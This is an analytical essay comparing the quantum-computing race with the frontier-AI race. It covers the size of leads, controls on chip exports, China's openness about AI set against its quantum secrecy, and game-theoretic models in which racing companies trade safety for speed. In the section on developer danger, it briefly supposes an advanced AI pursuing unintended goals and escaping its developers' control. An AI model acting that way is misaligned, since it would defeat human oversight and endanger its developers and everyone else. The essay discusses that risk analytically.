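The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission expects the first country to deploy quantum technology at scale to keep a durable lead, but leads in AI have been short. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since, according to The Next Web. In April 2026, the American lead in performance was less than three percentage points, despite the 23-fold difference in private investment.

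A lead measured in months is easier to interpret than one in percentage points. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated in December that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone could download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The lead therefore depends on the skill, and it looks about twice as large in hacking, the skill that most interests spy services. Neither figure covers companies' unreleased models.

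Anyone with enough computing power can download Kimi and test it, whereas a quantum computer's owner decides who can try it. The quantum lesson that governments react to claims nobody has checked therefore applies less to AI, at least for released models. The case for fixed legal thresholds is also weaker for AI, because no single number measures what a model can do.

As with code breaking, a short lead in AI could still be decisive. It could grow if AI took over the work of improving AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario that starts with a model able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but progress accelerates so sharply that the first half takes about 15. A rival three months behind would therefore be only halfway when the leader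 finished. Gan took the 18 months from another group's scenario and assumed how sharply progress speeds up, so this is an illustration, not a forecast.

### Which supplies can a government block?

Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips should work better than cutting off its supply of quantum parts. Engineers haven't settled on one way to build a quantum computer, so a country that can't buy parts for one design can try another. Chinese quantum computers still rely heavily on imported cooling, optical and control equipment, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, but companies in Wuhan supplied the high-end lasers for Hanyuan-1, a Chinese machine with 100 neutral-atom qubits. Chinese media reported in October 2025 that one Hanyuan-1 had gone to a subsidiary of China Mobile and that a customer in Pakistan had ordered another.

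Frontier AI depends on huge numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. This strengthens the lesson from quantum programs that controls work best on specialized goods that an industry needs in quantity and that take years to copy. Controls work poorly on finished models, because anyone who downloads a model can copy it endlessly and no government can recall it.

The supply chains of the two technologies are also starting to merge. Heffernan reports that IBM is designing machines that combine quantum and ordinary computing, with Nvidia at one American national laboratory and with AMD at another. If useful quantum computers turn out to need large numbers of AI chips, controls on those chips could slow China in both fields.

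### Why China hides one and gives away the other

China keeps most of its quantum research secret but supports the release of AI models for anyone to download. The most convincing explanation is that different kinds of organizations do the work. Most of China's leading quantum companies grew out of state laboratories and have the state as their main backer, while its AI companies gain customers by giving models away. Alibaba does this with Qwen but has left quantum research, reportedly under government pressure.

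Another explanation is that China is behind in AI, so its companies lose less by sharing. This probably explains part of the difference, but it fits quantum technology badly. China leads the world in quantum communication, yet its engineers have published the number of stations in their network and the speed of its slowest link.

Secrecy may also protect supplies, because a detailed description of a quantum laboratory could show American officials which foreign refrigerator or amplifier it can't do without. Downloading an AI model doesn't show them where its developer got the chips. The contrast between quantum and AI is also smaller than it first looks, because Chinese companies usually release finished AI models without the training data, and the authorities have reportedly discouraged some Chinese AI researchers from traveling to the United States.

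If ownership is the main cause, China's openness in AI could end quickly. The state might take control of the leading companies, or the companies might get far enough ahead to charge for their best models. China's quantum policy is a poor guide to its AI policy today, but it shows what the government tends to do when it runs the research itself.

Free AI models may also reduce the reward for winning. In Gan's model, AI labs that published every discovery immediately would slow down to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. Real releases come late and leave a lot out, so their effect is presumably much weaker.

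### When the developer is in danger

A quantum computer runs the program its operators give it. It threatens people whose messages it can decrypt, but its owner is in little danger unless rivals build one too. An advanced AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and escape their control, which could harm the developers along with everyone else.

This gives AI developers a selfish reason to be careful, but a weaker one than it should be, because a company that speeds up gets all the benefit of getting there sooner and bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule capped the computing power each could spend on making models more capable, the same progress would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%. Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25%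 of its computing power, without limiting speed, would lower the chance only to 53.6%.

The 75% is an assumption, and Gan also reports results for 25%. The comparison is still relevant to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race.

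Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies would slow down without a government forcing them. In their model a disaster ends both companies' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Suppose safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Suppose also that a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by about 20%, while a year of its rival's progress lowers them by about 10%. With these invented numbers, there are three possible outcomes:

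- If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the companies can't sustain a slower pace.
- Between 5% and 10%, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above 10%, racing forever no longer makes sense for either company.

The quantum lesson about cooperation reverses for AI, because a country can replace its own encryption but has no similar defense against a rival's AI disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. But a shared danger helps cooperation only if both sides believe in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

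### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote an early model of this problem, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking.
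- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI works safely if the team wins.
- The score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score always wins.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing, from 0 to 1. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0.

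Take two teams with μ = 2 and *e* = 1, so that each considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2.

If neither team knows either team's capability, each thinks it has a 50% chance of winning. Suppose one team cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9. This would raise its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams keep full safety and there is no disaster.

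If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice in this example is to set safety at half that capability. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.75 and scores 0.75, while team B chooses 0.6 and scores 0.6. Team A wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, team B sees that it is slightly behind. Because it considers losing as bad as a disaster, it drops all precautions and scores 1.2. Team A must also score 1.2 to stay in front, which limits its safety level to 0.3. It still wins, but the risk of disaster is 70%.

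Public knowledge can also make the race safer. If team B's capability were only 0.4, team A could take every precaution, score 0.5 and still win, so the risk would be zero. The danger comes when the teams learn that the race is close. The table averages over all the capabilities two teams could have, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if both know both |
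|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows but safer in the last, where skill matters less and the teams are less hostile. In that row, a team that knows only its own low capability takes large risks that may be unnecessary.

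### Secrecy or knowledge?

This result seems to contradict the common complaint about Chinese quantum research, that secrecy makes rivals misjudge each other and overreact. Both views have historical support. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production in 1957. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But in October 1957 the Soviet Union also launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which everyone could see. The United States hurried to launch its own and did so within four months, so accurate information sped up that race.

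The two views rest on different assumptions about what rivals believe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams may not know a rival's capability, but they know the true range of possibilities and don't exaggerate. Critics of quantum secrecy complain that governments assume the worst when they lack information, as the U.S.-China Commission does about code breaking. Information can correct such exaggerated fears, which the model leaves out.

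The views also differ on how much a small lead matters. In the original model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. They find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless small leads matter a great deal. In the case they plot, the threshold is where a team ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. If small leads matter less than that, team B gains too little from dropping its precautions.

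Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each team chooses its safety level only once. Fudenberg and Koh let companies watch each other and respond, and in their model secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose companies release models six months after building them, and safety again advances half as fast as AI can. A company that secretly broke an agreement to slow down could gain three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival noticed. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest letting outside evaluators of AI systems, such as METR, track what companies are building internally.

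The case for openness is fairly strong for quantum computing. A developer has no safety precautions to drop, at least none that would prevent a disaster, so the main mechanism in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't apply. Secrecy, however, can do harm, for example by wasting money and reducing contact between scientists.

AI is harder to judge because the leading companies are close together, and in the model, knowledge of rivals' progress does the most harm when competitors are close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to make unsafe choices in a two-player laboratory game. AI companies already know roughly how good their rivals' released models are, but they can still hide their unreleased work. Revealing that work is risky if rivals have no way to agree on a slower pace, but if they do, each needs to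 see that the other is keeping to the agreement.

### The case against the comparison

A critic could say that quantum programs show how governments behave when little is at stake. On this view, Congress could let its main quantum law expire because few voters or companies would notice. Australia could bet on a foreign company, and Britain could let one of its best start-ups go to an American buyer, because nobody yet needs a quantum computer to run a hospital or an army. The same governments might act very differently over AI, which already earns tens of billions of dollars a quarter, so their calm about quantum technology would be a poor guide to how they will handle it.

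The main competitors are different too. States set the goals of many quantum programs, but the most intense AI race is among a few American companies. A government may have trouble directing companies that spend far more on AI than it does. AI also changes in months, which leaves governments little time to agree on export controls. They needed about two years to agree on them for quantum technology.

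Quantum policy is also a questionable precedent because some of the AI controls came first. The United States restricted exports of AI chips in October 2022, nearly two years before it controlled quantum computers, and its 2023 order on investment in China covered both technologies. Officials may have copied their quantum policy from their AI policy, in which case finding the same pattern in both fields proves very little.

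The quantum record is still relevant to frontier AI because the same people make the decisions, often under the same laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote both the quantum rule and the chip rules, and the Commerce Department used the law behind the quantum rule to restrict Anthropic's models. China's venture guidance fund covers both fields, and the U.S.-China Commission makes the same first-mover argument for both. Officials under pressure tend to use the powers they already have, whether or not those powers suit the new problem.

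The quantum record is a good guide to which tools governments will try first. This holds even if quantum policy copied AI policy, because the inference depends on governments' habits, not on which policy came first. The record is a weaker guide to how hard governments will push or whether the tools will work. Shared institutions don't always lead to the same choice; for example, the rules for foreign staff at quantum companies differ from those at Anthropic.

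### Nuclear weapons, space and semiconductors

Just Security's *The Security Stakes in the Global Quantum Race* notes that commentators often compare the quantum race with the nuclear and space races. Each of those two races is a better guide to AI than quantum technology is on some points.

Nuclear weapons are the better precedent for a technology that might destroy its own makers. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to allow time for more calculations. His colleagues concluded that this was very unlikely, but some were still worried when they went ahead with the first test. Fear that Germany might build a bomb first had helped start the project, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

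*The IAEA Solution* analyzes another part of the nuclear record, pacts in which a country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In an AI version, the leader would need something valuable to share that didn't also help the follower build the dangerous system.

The space race is more useful than the quantum record for predicting how governments react to a public demonstration. Sputnik prompted a reaction that secret reports about Soviet progress had not, and an impressive AI model from a rival could do the same. But the space race was between state programs with few paying customers, so it is little help in predicting how companies that compete for profit will behave.

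Semiconductors are the best guide to how frontier AI is supplied. Private companies built the chip industry with government help, its products earn enormous revenue, and a few specialized suppliers can delay everyone else's production. AI also runs on chips, so controls on chips affect it directly. The comparison fails once a model is finished, because copying its file is far easier than building a chip factory, and because AI developers, unlike chipmakers, have reason to fear losing control of what they make.
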